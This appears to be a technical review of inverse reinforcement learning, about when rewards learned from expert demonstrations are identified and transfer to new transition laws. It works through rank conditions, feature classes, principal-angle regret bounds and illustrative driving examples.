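The left-hand side does not depend on the action. So x = γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ must be a function of the state whose expected value at the next step is the same whatever the agent does. Conversely, every such x gives exactly one pair of functions. With y = P_a x, they are

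v₁ = (x − γ₂y)/(γ₁ − γ₂) and v₂ = (x − γ₁y)/(γ₁ − γ₂).

The remaining ambiguity therefore has as many dimensions as there are linearly independent functions of the state, constants included, whose expected value at the next step does not depend on the agent's action. Rolland and colleagues conclude that two discount factors identify the reward if and only if the differences P_a − P_b between one action a and all other actions b, stacked vertically, have rank |S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had found an equivalent condition for identifying a reward that depends only on the state from a single expert.

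The light car meets this condition because the pedal fully determines the next state. An impatient driver (γ = 0.5) with the true reward presses the pedal 62 percent of the time, which is log-odds of 0.5. A reward that fits the patient driver predicts log-odds of 0.5 − 0.4w for the impatient one, so the observed 62 percent again implies w = 0.

Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned under two discount factors transfers to any third, even when the two leave some ambiguity in the reward, if there is an action a₀ whose transition matrix commutes with those of all other actions. This means that taking a₀ and then any other action leads to the same distribution over states as taking them in the opposite order.

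This works because the agent cannot influence the expected value of x at any future step. By definition, P_a x = y for every action a. Since the matrices commute, P_a y = P_a P_a₀ x = P_a₀ P_a x = P_a₀ y, so the agent cannot influence y one step ahead or x two steps ahead. The same argument extends to any number of steps. The remaining ambiguity is therefore a state-dependent bonus whose expected future amount is the same under every policy, so it cannot change the optimal policy at any discount factor.

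Rolland and colleagues also give a counterexample with three states and two actions that do not commute. The chance of being in state 3 at the next step is 30, 20 or 50 percent, depending only on the current state. But the action affects the chance of being there two steps ahead. From state 1, that chance is 34 percent after one action and 32 percent after the other. The rank for two discount factors is 4, but transfer to a third would require a rank of 5. A reward that fits two discount factors can therefore give the wrong policy at another, even one between them.

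Commutation is sufficient but not necessary. On the windy grid, moves near the edge do not commute, because an agent at the edge stays in place when it tries to leave the grid. Two experts with different discount factors were still enough for transfer to a third. The wind direction is redrawn at each step, so the agent cannot later influence anything it cannot influence one step ahead.

### Estimated transition laws

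The rank is unreliable when the transition laws are estimated, as happened with the rounded probabilities for the loaded van. In the rainy example, small estimation errors would make the weather seem to depend slightly on the pedals. The computed rank would rise from 5 to 7, and the observer would wrongly conclude that they can tell from the data whether the driver likes rain.

Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank with a threshold on singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. In the matrix for two experts, one singular value is always zero because of the constants, so identification requires the second smallest, σ, to be positive. Suppose each estimated transition matrix differs from the true one by at most ε in spectral norm, the largest factor by which the error matrix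 can stretch a vector. The true laws then meet the rank condition if the estimated matrix has

σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the error in the combined matrix. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value can change by more than this norm, so the true second smallest singular value must still be positive. (The theorem as printed refers to an eigenvalue, but the proof uses the singular value.)

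For the light and heavy cars, σ is 0.042, and the condition requires errors below 0.023. Rolland and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed gives about 17,000 simulated transitions per pedal in each car for 95 percent confidence. For the light car with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, σ is 0.33, and errors of up to 0.18 are acceptable.

The same numbers affect how errors in the observed policies carry over to the reward. Cao and colleagues recommend checking that the ratio of the largest to the second smallest singular value is not too large. It is about 51 for the light and heavy cars and 7.5 for the two discount factors. An observer who mistakes the heavy car's 69 percent for 71 infers w = −1, the reward that merely copies the light car's driver. Mistaking the impatient driver's 62 percent for 64 gives w of about −0.2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition alone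 does not guarantee a good reward when the experts' policies are known only approximately.

A σ above the threshold can confirm that the reward is identified, but a σ below it is inconclusive. The threshold also cannot confirm that a reward transfers without being identified, because that requires some singular values to be exactly zero. To establish that, the observer must know something about the environment's structure, for example that drivers do not affect the weather.

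### Experiments

Rolland and colleagues ran an experiment with random transition laws, in which the rank was always the required 35. They also computed the reward, and it matched the true one up to a constant. Cao and colleagues had used the same setting without checking whether their own condition held.

A more structured test used a grid of 100 cells in which the agent moved up, down, left or right. With probability α, a move took it to a random neighboring cell instead. The reward depended on the cell and included a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. Two experts with α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 and the same discount factor of 0.9 were enough to identify this reward up to a constant. Two experts with the same α and different discount factors were also enough.

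On the windy grid of 400 states, where the experts differed only in their wind probabilities, each additional expert up to the fourth reduced the ambiguity. Four experts were enough for transfer, and adding more brought no gain. Rolland and colleagues conjectured that this number is linked to how many values the wind can take.

A new calculation, based on 100 cells and four wind directions, supports the conjecture. Consider a shaping term that fits all K experts, and let v(cell, wind) be the function that produces it. Replacing one expert's wind probabilities with another's changes the average of v over wind directions, and this change must be the same in every cell. Otherwise the agent's moves would affect it. Each new expert adds one such condition per cell, as long as the new wind distribution is not a weighted combination of the earlier ones, where weights may be negative but must add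 up to one:

| Number of experts | Dimensions of ambiguity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 301 |
| 3 | 202 |
| 4 | 103 |
| 5 or more | 103 |

Four distributions over four directions are generally enough to express every other one as a linear combination. The functions v still possible after observing four experts have the form f(cell) + g(wind). The shaping term of f does not involve the wind probabilities, because the next cell depends only on the current cell, the current wind and the move. The shaping term of g is a bonus that depends only on the current wind, plus a constant that depends on the wind probabilities. Neither term therefore changes which behavior is optimal under any wind distribution.

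The third environment models corporate investment. A firm chooses how much to invest, which determines its capital, while its productivity follows an exogenous random process. With 20 levels each of capital and productivity, there are 400 states, and identification from two experts requires a rank of 799. Rolland and colleagues used two firms whose productivity shocks had volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and found a rank of 552, so the reward was far from identified. The recovered reward still gave the optimal policy for a third firm, whose volatility is given as 0.6. Expressing the reward through three known features would remove the ambiguity.

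A rank of 552 leaves 248 dimensions of ambiguity, many more than the 20 that an exogenous variable with 20 values guarantees. The rest can come from functions of productivity whose expected value next period is the same under both volatilities. Since the firms also adjust capital in the same way, the observer cannot rule out a separate shaping function of this kind at each capital level. If there are d linearly independent functions of this kind, and the firm can move freely between capital levels, the ambiguity has 20 + 19d dimensions, which equals 248 when d = 12. Transfer to the third firm then requires these 12 functions to have the same expected values under its volatility too. In practice, such counts also depend on the threshold below which the software treats a singular value as zero.

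### Thin families of targets

These successes do not contradict the theorem that transfer to all transition laws near the source requires identifying the reward up to a constant, because they concern a different set of targets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the theorem as a result about full-dimensional sets, which contain every transition law within some small distance of at least one of their members. In such a set, each transition probability can change slightly on its own, except that probabilities must add up to one.

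The targets in the experiments form much smaller families. A distribution over four wind directions has three free parameters, while a transition law on 400 states and 4 actions has 638,400. In the investment model, only the volatility varies. Changing the wind probabilities or the volatility never gives the agent any influence over the wind or productivity. The theorem relies on nearby laws outside such families. At least one of the two laws in the proof by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour must break the structure that protected the learned reward.

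How far the target differs from the sources is therefore a poor guide to whether transfer will succeed. If the learned reward for the light car in the rain includes a penalty of 200 for each rainy step, it fits every expert who cannot affect the weather. It also transfers exactly to a place where it rains 90 percent of the time, as long as the driver still cannot affect the rain. But if pressing the pedal raises the chance of rain at the next step from 50 to 51 percent, each press adds 0.9 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.8 to the expected penalty, and the share of pressing falls from 71 to 29 percent. With a penalty of 5, it would fall only to 70 percent.

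## Restricting the class of rewards

An assumption about what the reward depends on can replace demonstrations from a second driver. Every reward consistent with the light car driver's behavior gives 0.9w less for pressing than for easing. An observer who knows that this driver cares about speed and not about the pedals can conclude that w is zero, which leaves the true reward plus a constant.

In general, suppose the true reward r belongs to a linear class L, a set of rewards that is closed under addition and scaling. The learner returns a reward r + u that fits the expert and also lies in L, so u belongs to both L and the source's shaping subspace. As before, r + u transfers if and only if u is also a shaping term in the target. Transfer is therefore guaranteed exactly when

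L ∩ U_source ⊆ U_target.

The class L now takes the place of the second expert's shaping subspace. If L and U_source share at most the constants, the learned reward transfers to every transition law. L can be quite large, with up to |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, because two subspaces in general position meet only at zero if their dimensions add up to no more than that of the whole space. But the classes people use in practice have structure, which may coincide with the structure of the environment.

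### Rewards that depend only on the state

Let L be the set of all rewards that ignore the action. A shaping term v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') belongs to L if it is the same for every action, which means that

P_a v = P_b v for all actions a and b.

The remaining ambiguity comes from functions v whose expected value at the next step does not depend on the agent's action. These functions form the kernel of the matrix obtained by fixing one action a and stacking the differences P_a − P_b for all other actions b. The kernel always contains the constant functions, and different functions give different shaping terms, so the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues found the same condition for two experts who differ only in their discount factor.

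For the light car, the matrix has two identical rows, (1, −1), so its rank is 1, as required. The restriction also makes the inference less sensitive to errors. When the observer compared two drivers, misreading 69 percent as 71 turned the learned reward into a copy of the source policy. With a state-only reward, misreading the light car's 71 percent as 73 only raises the estimated value of a fast step from 1 to 1.1.

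The restriction is not always enough. In the version of the task with rain, the light car has four states, and the rank is 1 instead of the required 3. The three free dimensions are the constant, a bonus for rain, and the number b that shifts the reward for fast steps between wet and dry roads. All three are functions of the state, so the restriction does not remove them. Watching the drivers of both the light and heavy cars left the same three dimensions free, so the restriction helps here only as much as observing the second driver does. The learned reward can still fail in a drier place.

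### Decomposability

Fu, Luo and Levine built the state-only restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's. As Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) describe it in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the classifier gives a transition the probability exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)) of coming from the expert, where π is the learner's policy and

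f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is the learned reward, and h is a function that accounts for the shaping. When the learner matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than guess, so f must equal log π(a|s). With λ = 1 and deterministic transitions, the expert's policy satisfies log π(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so g = r and h = V are a solution. If the transitions are random, f varies with the next state but log π does not, so they generally can't be equal for every transition.

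Fu and colleagues' first theorem gives conditions under which this solution is essentially the only one. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, the learner finds a state-only reward that makes the same policy optimal, and the environment is decomposable. Then the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all transition laws. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

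The proof is short for deterministic transitions. Let b(s) be the difference between the two rewards. Since b(s) = v(s) − γv(s') for every possible next state s', all next states of s have the same v. Linked states therefore have the same v, and if all states are linked, v and b are constant. By the same argument, the rank of the stacked differences is |S| minus the number of linked groups, so decomposability and the rank condition are equivalent in a deterministic environment.

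Suppose a piece on a chessboard must move to a neighboring square at every step, and turns back if it would leave the board. Each move changes the color of its square, so there are two linked groups, white and black. A bonus for standing on black squares then adds the same total to every policy's return, so the observer cannot detect it. In a target where the piece may stand still, an agent with a large enough bonus would go to a black square and stay there.

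With random transitions, decomposability is no longer sufficient, because the equation for b determines only the average of v over next states. For example, the light car in the rain can reach both a rainy and a dry state at every step, at either speed. All four of its states are therefore linked, but the bonus for rain and b remain unknown.

The second theorem of Fu and colleagues is a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that is disentangled for all transition laws must also depend only on the state. For rewards on state-action pairs, this holds because there are two laws whose shaping subspaces share only the constants, so the learned reward can differ from the true one only by a constant. For rewards on transitions, the theorem needs an exception for the shaping terms v(s) − γv(s'), which do not change optimal behavior under any law.

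### A rank criterion from the expert's own transitions

Zhang and colleagues report that later studies found poor transfer with the adversarial method, and that these studies blamed either decomposability or gaps in the proof that training recovers the reward. They propose a replacement for decomposability that they consider easier to verify. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the expert chooses the actions. Their first theorem states that, as γ approaches 1, a recovered state-only reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if

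rank(P_π − I) = |S| − 1.

The condition is neither necessary nor sufficient, although they describe it as both, because averaging over the expert's actions removes the comparison between actions that makes the reward identifiable. Only one equation per state remains, b = v − γP_π v, and for any v there is a b that satisfies it. In the proof, they infer that v is constant from the solutions of this system with b = 0, but b is the unknown difference between the rewards.

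The criterion tests whether the expert's behavior eventually leads into a single set of states that it never leaves. The table uses new calculations to compare the criterion with the condition on the stacked differences. In the car with disconnected pedals, the speed at the next step is random whatever the driver does. At the crossroads, the agent can wait or enter one of two dead ends, which it can never leave.

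| Environment | Rank of stacked differences (required) | Is a state-only reward identified? | Rank of P_π − I (required by Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light car | 1 (1) | yes | 1 (1) |
| Light car in the rain | 1 (3) | no | 3 (3) |
| Chessboard | 62 (63) | no | 63 (63) |
| Car with disconnected pedals | 0 (1) | no | 1 (1) |
| Crossroads with two dead ends | 2 (2) | yes | 1 (2) |

The criterion is met when the pedals are disconnected, even though the driver presses half the time under every state-only reward and the observer therefore learns nothing about the reward. At the crossroads, the observer can identify the reward because the agent's choices show the relative values of waiting and of both dead ends, but the criterion fails.

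Zhang and colleagues' main result is that P_π − I almost always has the required rank when there are many states. They treat P_π as random because the observer often doesn't know it. Each row is an independent draw from a flat Dirichlet distribution, made by drawing |S| independent exponential variables and dividing each by their sum. They prove that P_π − I has one singular value equal to zero and that, as |S| grows, all the others are within order |S|^(−1/4) of 1 with high probability.

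The proof uses the fact that such a matrix is close to one with 1/|S| in every entry. Multiplying a function by that uniform matrix replaces it with its average. Subtracting the identity from the uniform matrix gives a matrix that sends constant functions to zero and flips the sign of functions that average to zero, so one singular value is zero and the rest are 1. The proof then bounds how far the random deviations can move these singular values. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the predicted pattern.

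The theorem does not require the exponential distribution, and it allows obstacles that set some entries to zero in a limited number of rows. But the agent could still jump from almost every state to almost any other in one step. In a maze it can reach only neighboring cells, so nearly all entries in every row are zero. In their maze simulations, Zhang and colleagues saw the singular values move away from 1 as the barriers became wider.

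In the same random model, if the transition laws of two actions are drawn independently, their difference has rank |S| − 1 with probability one, so a state-only reward is identified. But identification becomes more fragile as the number of states grows, because each action can lead to almost any state and the two laws become harder to tell apart. The largest singular value of their difference is about 2.8/√|S|, which is 0.09 for 900 states.

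Zhang and colleagues regard the rank condition as met, so they attribute poor transfer to the training algorithm. They recommend recovering the reward with proximal policy optimization, which learns only from the current policy's data, and training in the target environment with soft actor-critic, which reuses older data. They report better transfer with this combination in mazes and with a simulated four-legged robot. More stable training may well help, but it can't supply information missing from the demonstrations.

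### Rewards built from known features

A learner may instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r = Φw, where the matrix Φ has one column per feature. With a single expert and no safety constraints, a condition from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reduces to

rank[Φ, E − γP] = rank Φ + |S|.

This means that no nonzero combination of features is a shaping term. If the regularizer is strictly convex and steep, and the true reward is in the class, the reward is then identified exactly. The condition is sufficient for transfer but not necessary, since it fails whenever the features can produce a constant, and a constant does not affect transfer. In that case, a rank one lower is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

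With safety constraints, the matrix also includes a column for each constraint cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this version on a grid of 36 cells with limits on how often the agent could enter two marked areas. They learned a reward with the limits in place, then used it without them. With one feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, the condition held, and the resulting occupancy measure differed from the optimal one by a total of 0.0000001. With a feature for every cell, the condition failed and the difference was 0.02. The safety costs are functions of the cell, so the larger class includes them, and the learned reward can wrongly include part of a cost.

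Rolland and colleagues combine features with a second expert. Their matrix has 2|S| + d columns:

| First expert | Second expert | Features |
|---|---|---|
| E − γ₁P₁ | E − γ₂P₂ | 0 |
| E − γ₁P₁ | 0 | Φ |

Its kernel describes the rewards that lie in both shaping subspaces and in the feature class. If the features are linearly independent and cannot produce a constant, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the reward exactly. If the features can produce a constant, identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 2|S| + d − 1.

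They applied this test to the corporate investment model, where two firms had given a rank of 552 instead of 799 when no features were used. The three features are the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. With these features, the rank is 803 = 2·400 + 3, so all three weights are identified.

That result appears to depend on how the model rounds capital. A firm with capital k, depreciation rate δ and investment rate a has k' = (1 − δ)k + ak in the next period. The potential v(k) = k then gives the shaping term

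k − γk' = [1/(1 − δ) − γ] · (1 − δ)k − γ · ak,

which is a combination of the second and third features. It belongs to both firms' shaping subspaces if they differ only in the volatility of their productivity. The rank could then be at most 802, so a rank of 803 means that the grid of 20 capital levels must break the equation for k' somewhere. Without rounding, an observer could not tell whether the firm values its capital more and also finds investment more expensive. This would not affect predictions for a firm with a different volatility, but it could for a firm whose capital depreciates faster.

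### Rewards that depend on the next state

Enlarging the class has the opposite effect. If the reward may be any function r̄(s,a,s'), the demonstrations restrict only its average under the source law, and that only up to shaping. Each state-action pair has |S| possible rewards and one average, so |S||A|(|S| − 1) additional dimensions are free. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the same ambiguity, but the dimension printed in their appendix is larger.)

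Suppose the source and target have different transition probabilities for some pair (s,a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so one can change the rewards for the next states to give them any average under the target's probabilities while keeping their average under the source's the same. The learned reward can therefore make action a look arbitrarily good or bad in the target. With at least two actions, transfer is guaranteed only if the source and target have identical transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues had already shown that identifying a reward up to such changes is not enough for a new environment.

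Every state-action reward transferred exactly to the loaded van, but a reward that also depends on the next state may not. In the empty van, pressing when slow leads to fast 60 percent of the time, so the observer can add 20 to the reward for succeeding and subtract 30 for staying slow without changing the expected reward (0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30). In the loaded van, pressing succeeds only 54 percent of the time, so the same change lowers the expected reward for pressing by 3, and the share of pressing when slow falls from 61 to 11 percent.

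A reward that depends only on the next state does not cause this problem. A reward of g(s') for arriving in s' has the same discounted value as a reward of g(s')/γ one step later for being in s'. The two discounted totals differ only by the initial state's reward, which no policy can change. An observer who knows that the driver wants to arrive in the fast state can therefore learn a state-only reward and use it in any car.

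### When the true reward lies outside the class

The rank conditions guarantee that at most one reward in the class fits, up to a constant, but not that this reward is the true one. In the light car, rewards that depend only on the pedal also intersect the shaping subspace only in the constants. An observer who assumes this class finds a reward of 0.9 for pressing the pedal, which fits perfectly but only reproduces the source policy.

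The class can fit the behavior perfectly whenever the true reward equals a member of the class plus a shaping term of the source. Suppose the driver gets 1 for each fast step but loses 1.35 for fuel at each press. In the light car, this driver presses only 39 percent of the time in each state. An observer who assumes a state-only reward reproduces this behavior exactly with a reward of −0.5 for each fast step, and concludes that the driver dislikes speed.

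| Environment | Pressing, true reward | Pressing, learned state-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Light car (source) | 39% | 39% |
| Heavy car | 37% | 40% |
| Light car with swapped pedals | 10% | 61% |

With swapped pedals, easing carries no penalty and leads to speed, so the true driver almost always eases. An ordinary maximizer of the learned reward would always press. Starting slow, it would collect a total true reward of −13.5 instead of 9.

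Sometimes no reward in the class can reproduce the expert's behavior, which shows that the class is wrong. For example, any state-only reward makes the light car's driver press equally often in both states, so no such reward fits a driver who presses 90 percent of the time when slow and 50 percent when fast. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the standard min-max method then returns the reward in the class for which the expert is least suboptimal. With an unbounded linear class and entropy regularization, the policy for that reward matches the expert's average features. For state-only rewards, the policy therefore visits each state as often as the expert does.

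If the driver starts slow, the method returns a reward of about 0.75 for each fast step, under which the driver presses 66 percent of the time in both states. This gives the right share of time at each speed in the light car, but the reward no longer explains the individual choices. The transfer criterion assumes that some reward in the class fits the expert exactly, so it does not apply to this reward.

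## Regret bounds from principal angles

The rank test assumes that the learned reward fits the experts exactly, which is almost never possible with finite data. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave an example in which a reward that fits almost perfectly fails badly in a new environment, even though the sources pass the test. They replaced the yes-or-no test with angles between the shaping subspaces and used these angles to bound the transfer regret.

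### Two good fits and a bad transfer

Their example has two states and two actions, so it can be restated as a version of the driving task. The driver gets a reward of 1 for each fast step, with λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting slow or fast. The observer watches this driver in two cars whose pedals have almost no effect. In the first car, the next step is slow with probability 0.75 whatever the driver does. In the second, the next step is slow with probability 0.25 + β if the driver eases off when slow, and 0.25 otherwise.

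Suppose the observer learns the opposite of the true reward, −1 for each fast step. In the first car, the driver presses the pedal half the time under either reward, so the learned reward fits perfectly. In the second car, the pedal matters only when the car is slow. The table gives new calculations for three values of β. Its last column shows how much value the driver's actual behavior loses, measured by the learned reward.

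| β | Pressing when slow, true reward | Pressing when slow, learned reward | Expert's regret under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0.013 |
| 0.75 | 71% | 23% | 1.8 |

The rank is 3 for every positive β, so an observer who knew both policies exactly could identify the reward up to a constant. But with β = 0.01, the gap between 50.2 and 49.8 percent equals two standard errors only after about 49,000 recorded choices in the slow state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the expert's regret is at most proportional to β. For small β, the regret shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to β².

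The target is a car that stays slow only while the driver eases off. Any press when slow makes it fast, and it then stays fast forever. In the fast state the two pedals have the same effect, so the driver randomizes evenly and collects an entropy bonus of log 2 at every step. This gives the values and the probability of leaving the slow state:

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| V(fast) | 10(1 + log 2) = 16.93 | 10(−1 + log 2) = −3.07 |
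| V(slow), from the soft Bellman equation | 15.48 | 0.42 |
| Probability of pressing when slow, exp(0.9 V(fast) − V(slow)) | 0.79 | 0.04 |

The driver with the learned reward avoids the fast state because entering it would incur a penalty of 1 at every later step. Under the true reward, this policy is worth 5.85 from the slow state, a loss of 9.63. The loss from the fast state is zero, so the regret averaged over the two starting states is 4.81. This regret is a discounted total that includes the entropy bonus.

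(The formula for the target law in the paper and in its appendix instead makes the car slow after easing when fast, and fast in all other cases. That law would give a regret of 1.14. The reported 4.81 matches the law used here.)

### Regret as a divergence between policies

To explain such failures, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first express regret as a distance between behaviors. An agent with reward r' chooses the occupancy measure μ that maximizes r'·μ − f(μ), where f is the regularizer. Let μ' be the best choice. The regret of any other μ under r' is then equal to the Bregman divergence

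D_f(μ, μ') = f(μ) − f(μ') − ∇f(μ')·(μ − μ').

The Bregman divergence here is the gap at μ between the convex function f and its tangent at μ'.

With a steep regularizer, the characterization of consistent rewards shows that r' equals ∇f(μ') plus a shaping term. Shaping terms are perpendicular to μ − μ', so replacing r' with ∇f(μ') in the formula for regret does not change the regret, and the result is the divergence. Occupancy measures sum to one, so this regret is 1 − γ times the discounted total and can be read as regret per step. The 4.81 becomes 0.481 in these units, which all bounds in the rest of this section use.

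For Shannon entropy, the divergence is

D_f(μ, μ') = λ Σ ν(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π'(·|s)), summed over states s,

where π and π' are the policies for μ and μ', ν(s) is the frequency with which π visits s, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π'(a|s)). Regret therefore adds up the differences between the policies at the states that the worse policy visits. In the example, the driver with the learned reward spends an expected 3.64 discounted steps in the slow state, where the divergence between leaving with probability 0.04 and 0.79 is 1.321. The product is again 4.81.

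### Regret and the distance between rewards

The next step connects behavior to rewards. Since shaping does not affect behavior, the distance between two rewards should ignore it:

d_P(r, r') = the minimum over v of ‖r − r' + (E − γP)v‖.

The distance d_P(r, r') is the length of the part of r − r' perpendicular to U_P, so it depends on the transition law P. Ignoring only constants gives a distance d(r, r') that does not depend on P. Every shaping subspace contains the constants, so d_P(r, r') ≤ d(r, r') for every P.

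In the example, the true and learned rewards differ by 2 in the fast state and 0 in the slow state. Removing the constant part leaves (−1, −1, 1, 1), in the order slow-ease, slow-press, fast-ease, fast-press. In the first car, the shaping term with v(slow) = 0 and v(fast) = 1 becomes (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) after the same operation. The difference is exactly twice this, so the distance is zero. In the second car with β = 0.01, the distance is 0.013. In the target, the shaping term becomes (0.175, −0.725, 0.275, 0.275), which points in quite a different direction, and the distance is

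√(4 − 1.1²/0.7075) = 1.51.

The squared length of the difference is 4, its inner product with the shaping term is 1.1, and the squared length of the shaping term is 0.7075.

The central lemma says that distance and regret control each other. If μ is optimal for r, then its regret under r' satisfies

(σ/2) d_P(r, r')² ≤ regret ≤ d_P(r, r')² / (2η).

Besides steepness, the lemma assumes that every policy visits every state with frequency at least ν_min > 0. It also requires f to be η-strongly convex, meaning that f rises above its tangent at μ by at least (η/2)‖μ' − μ‖² at every other μ'. The gradient of f must change at a bounded rate on sets of occupancy measures that stay away from the boundary. The constant σ depends on the reward class, which must be bounded.

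To prove the upper bound, let μ and μ' be optimal for r and r'. The divergences D_f(μ, μ') and D_f(μ', μ) add up to (r − r')·(μ − μ'). This product is at most d_P(r, r')x, where x = ‖μ − μ'‖, because shaping again does not change it. The second divergence is at least ηx²/2, so the first is at most d_P(r, r')x − ηx²/2. Maximizing over x bounds the first divergence by d_P(r, r')²/(2η).

For the lower bound, consider how much an agent with reward r' could gain by moving away from μ. Let δ be the part of r' − r that is perpendicular to U_P. Moving from μ to μ + αδ respects the flow constraints and raises the agent's objective by at least

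α‖δ‖² − (L/2)α²‖δ‖²,

where L limits how fast the gradient of f changes. Since ‖δ‖ = d_P(r, r'), a small enough step α gives a gain proportional to the squared distance. The step must also be small enough to keep all frequencies positive. If the expert takes some action very rarely, L is large and the possible steps are short, so σ is small and a large error in the reward may hardly show in behavior.

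The lemma's lower bound implies that a good fit in the source environments makes the distance between the learned and true rewards small there. If the distance is also small in the target, the upper bound guarantees small regret. But small distances in the sources do not guarantee a small distance in the target. In the example, the distance is 0 in one source and 0.013 in the other, but 1.51 in the target.

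### Principal angles

Two planes in three-dimensional space meet in a line, and a single angle describes the tilt between them. Subspaces of higher dimension need several angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen. The process continues until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

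Two shaping subspaces have |S| principal angles, and the first is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second angle is positive exactly when the subspaces share only the constants, which is the rank condition for identifying the reward. The largest angle is zero exactly when the subspaces coincide, which guarantees exact transfer from one environment to the other.

A computer can find all the principal angles at once from two matrices, B and B', whose columns are orthonormal bases for the column spaces of E − γP and E − γP'. The singular values of BᵀB' are the cosines of the angles.

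With two states, removing the constants leaves one direction in each subspace. For the light car it is (−0.05, −0.95, 0.95, 0.05), and for the heavy car (−0.05, −0.5, 0.5, 0.05). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.9989, so the angle is only 2.7 degrees. The same calculation for other pairs gives

| Two environments, γ = 0.9 | Second principal angle |
|---|---|
| Van and loaded van | 0° |
| The two cars in the example, β = 0.01 | 0.4° |
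| Light car and heavy car | 2.7° |
| The two cars in the example, β = 0.75 | 36° |
| Van and van with swapped pedals | 47° |
| Light car and light car with swapped pedals | 84° |

The last pair is much more informative than the light and heavy cars, although both pairs have rank 3. For a reward that fits the light car's driver, the log-odds of pressing with swapped pedals are −0.9 − 1.8w. An error of two percentage points in the probability of pressing with swapped pedals therefore changes w by only 0.05, compared with 1 for the same error with the heavy car.

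Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that similar transition laws have small angles:

sin θ_max ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) √(|S|/|A|) ‖P − P'‖,

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. The converse is false. With β = 0, the two cars in the example have very different transition laws, since the next step is slow with probability 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. But the change is the same for every state and action, so it only adds a constant to each shaping term and the angle is zero.

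The angles, unlike the rank, change gradually with errors in the transition laws. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the error in the sine of each angle is at most (γ/(1 − γ))√(|S|/|A|) times the sum of the errors in the two estimated laws. For two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, this factor is 9. To be sure that the angle between the light and heavy cars is positive, the observer needs a total error below about 0.005.

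### Two experts and any target

Suppose that two experts share the true reward r and that each has a regret of at most ε̂ under the learned reward r̂. Let θ₂ be the second principal angle between their environments. The theorem for this case states that, under the assumptions of the lemma, r̂ transfers to every transition law with regret at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The proof bounds the length ℓ of the difference r̂ − r after removing its constant part. By the lower bound in the lemma, this difference lies within √(2ε̂/σ) of both shaping subspaces. If it makes angles φ₁ and φ₂ with them, then

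ℓ sin φ₁ ≤ √(2ε̂/σ) and ℓ sin φ₂ ≤ √(2ε̂/σ).

Apart from the constants, every direction in one subspace is at least θ₂ away from every direction in the other, so φ₁ + φ₂ ≥ θ₂. The larger of the two angles is therefore at least θ₂/2, which gives

ℓ ≤ √(2ε̂/σ) / sin(θ₂/2).

When the angle between the two subspaces is small, a long error vector can be close to both. In the example with β = 0.01, the error vector's distances from the subspaces are 0 and 0.013, which allow a length of up to 4. Its actual length is 2.

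The distance between the rewards in any target is at most ℓ, so the lemma's upper bound limits the regret there to ℓ²/(2η), which is the theorem's ε. For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the bound. If the experts are exactly optimal under r̂ (ε̂ = 0), any positive angle gives exact transfer, as in earlier results by Cao and colleagues and by Rolland and colleagues.

The theorem also assumes that the agent in the target is regularized. For an ordinary maximizer, one can combine the bound on ℓ with another result in the paper, which limits regret to twice the distance between the rewards under any regularizer. This gives a regret of at most 2√(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2). The bound scales with the square root of ε̂, so making ε̂ a hundred times smaller makes the bound only ten times smaller.

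With more than two experts, one can apply the theorem to the pair with the largest second angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the resulting bound may be far from the best possible, since it ignores information from the other experts. If each pair leaves some ambiguity that a third expert would remove, the second angle is zero for every pair and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem also gives no regret bound for the drivers in the rain, because the second angle between any two of their environments is zero. It covers all targets at once, including those where the driver can influence the rain, so it cannot use the structure that allows exact transfer to some of them.

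### One expert and a nearby target

With a single expert, the guarantee depends on how close the target is to the source. Let θ_max be the largest principal angle between them, and let D be the largest distance between any two rewards in the class. If the expert has a regret of at most ε̂ under r̂, then the regret in the target is at most

ε = (2/η) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max }.

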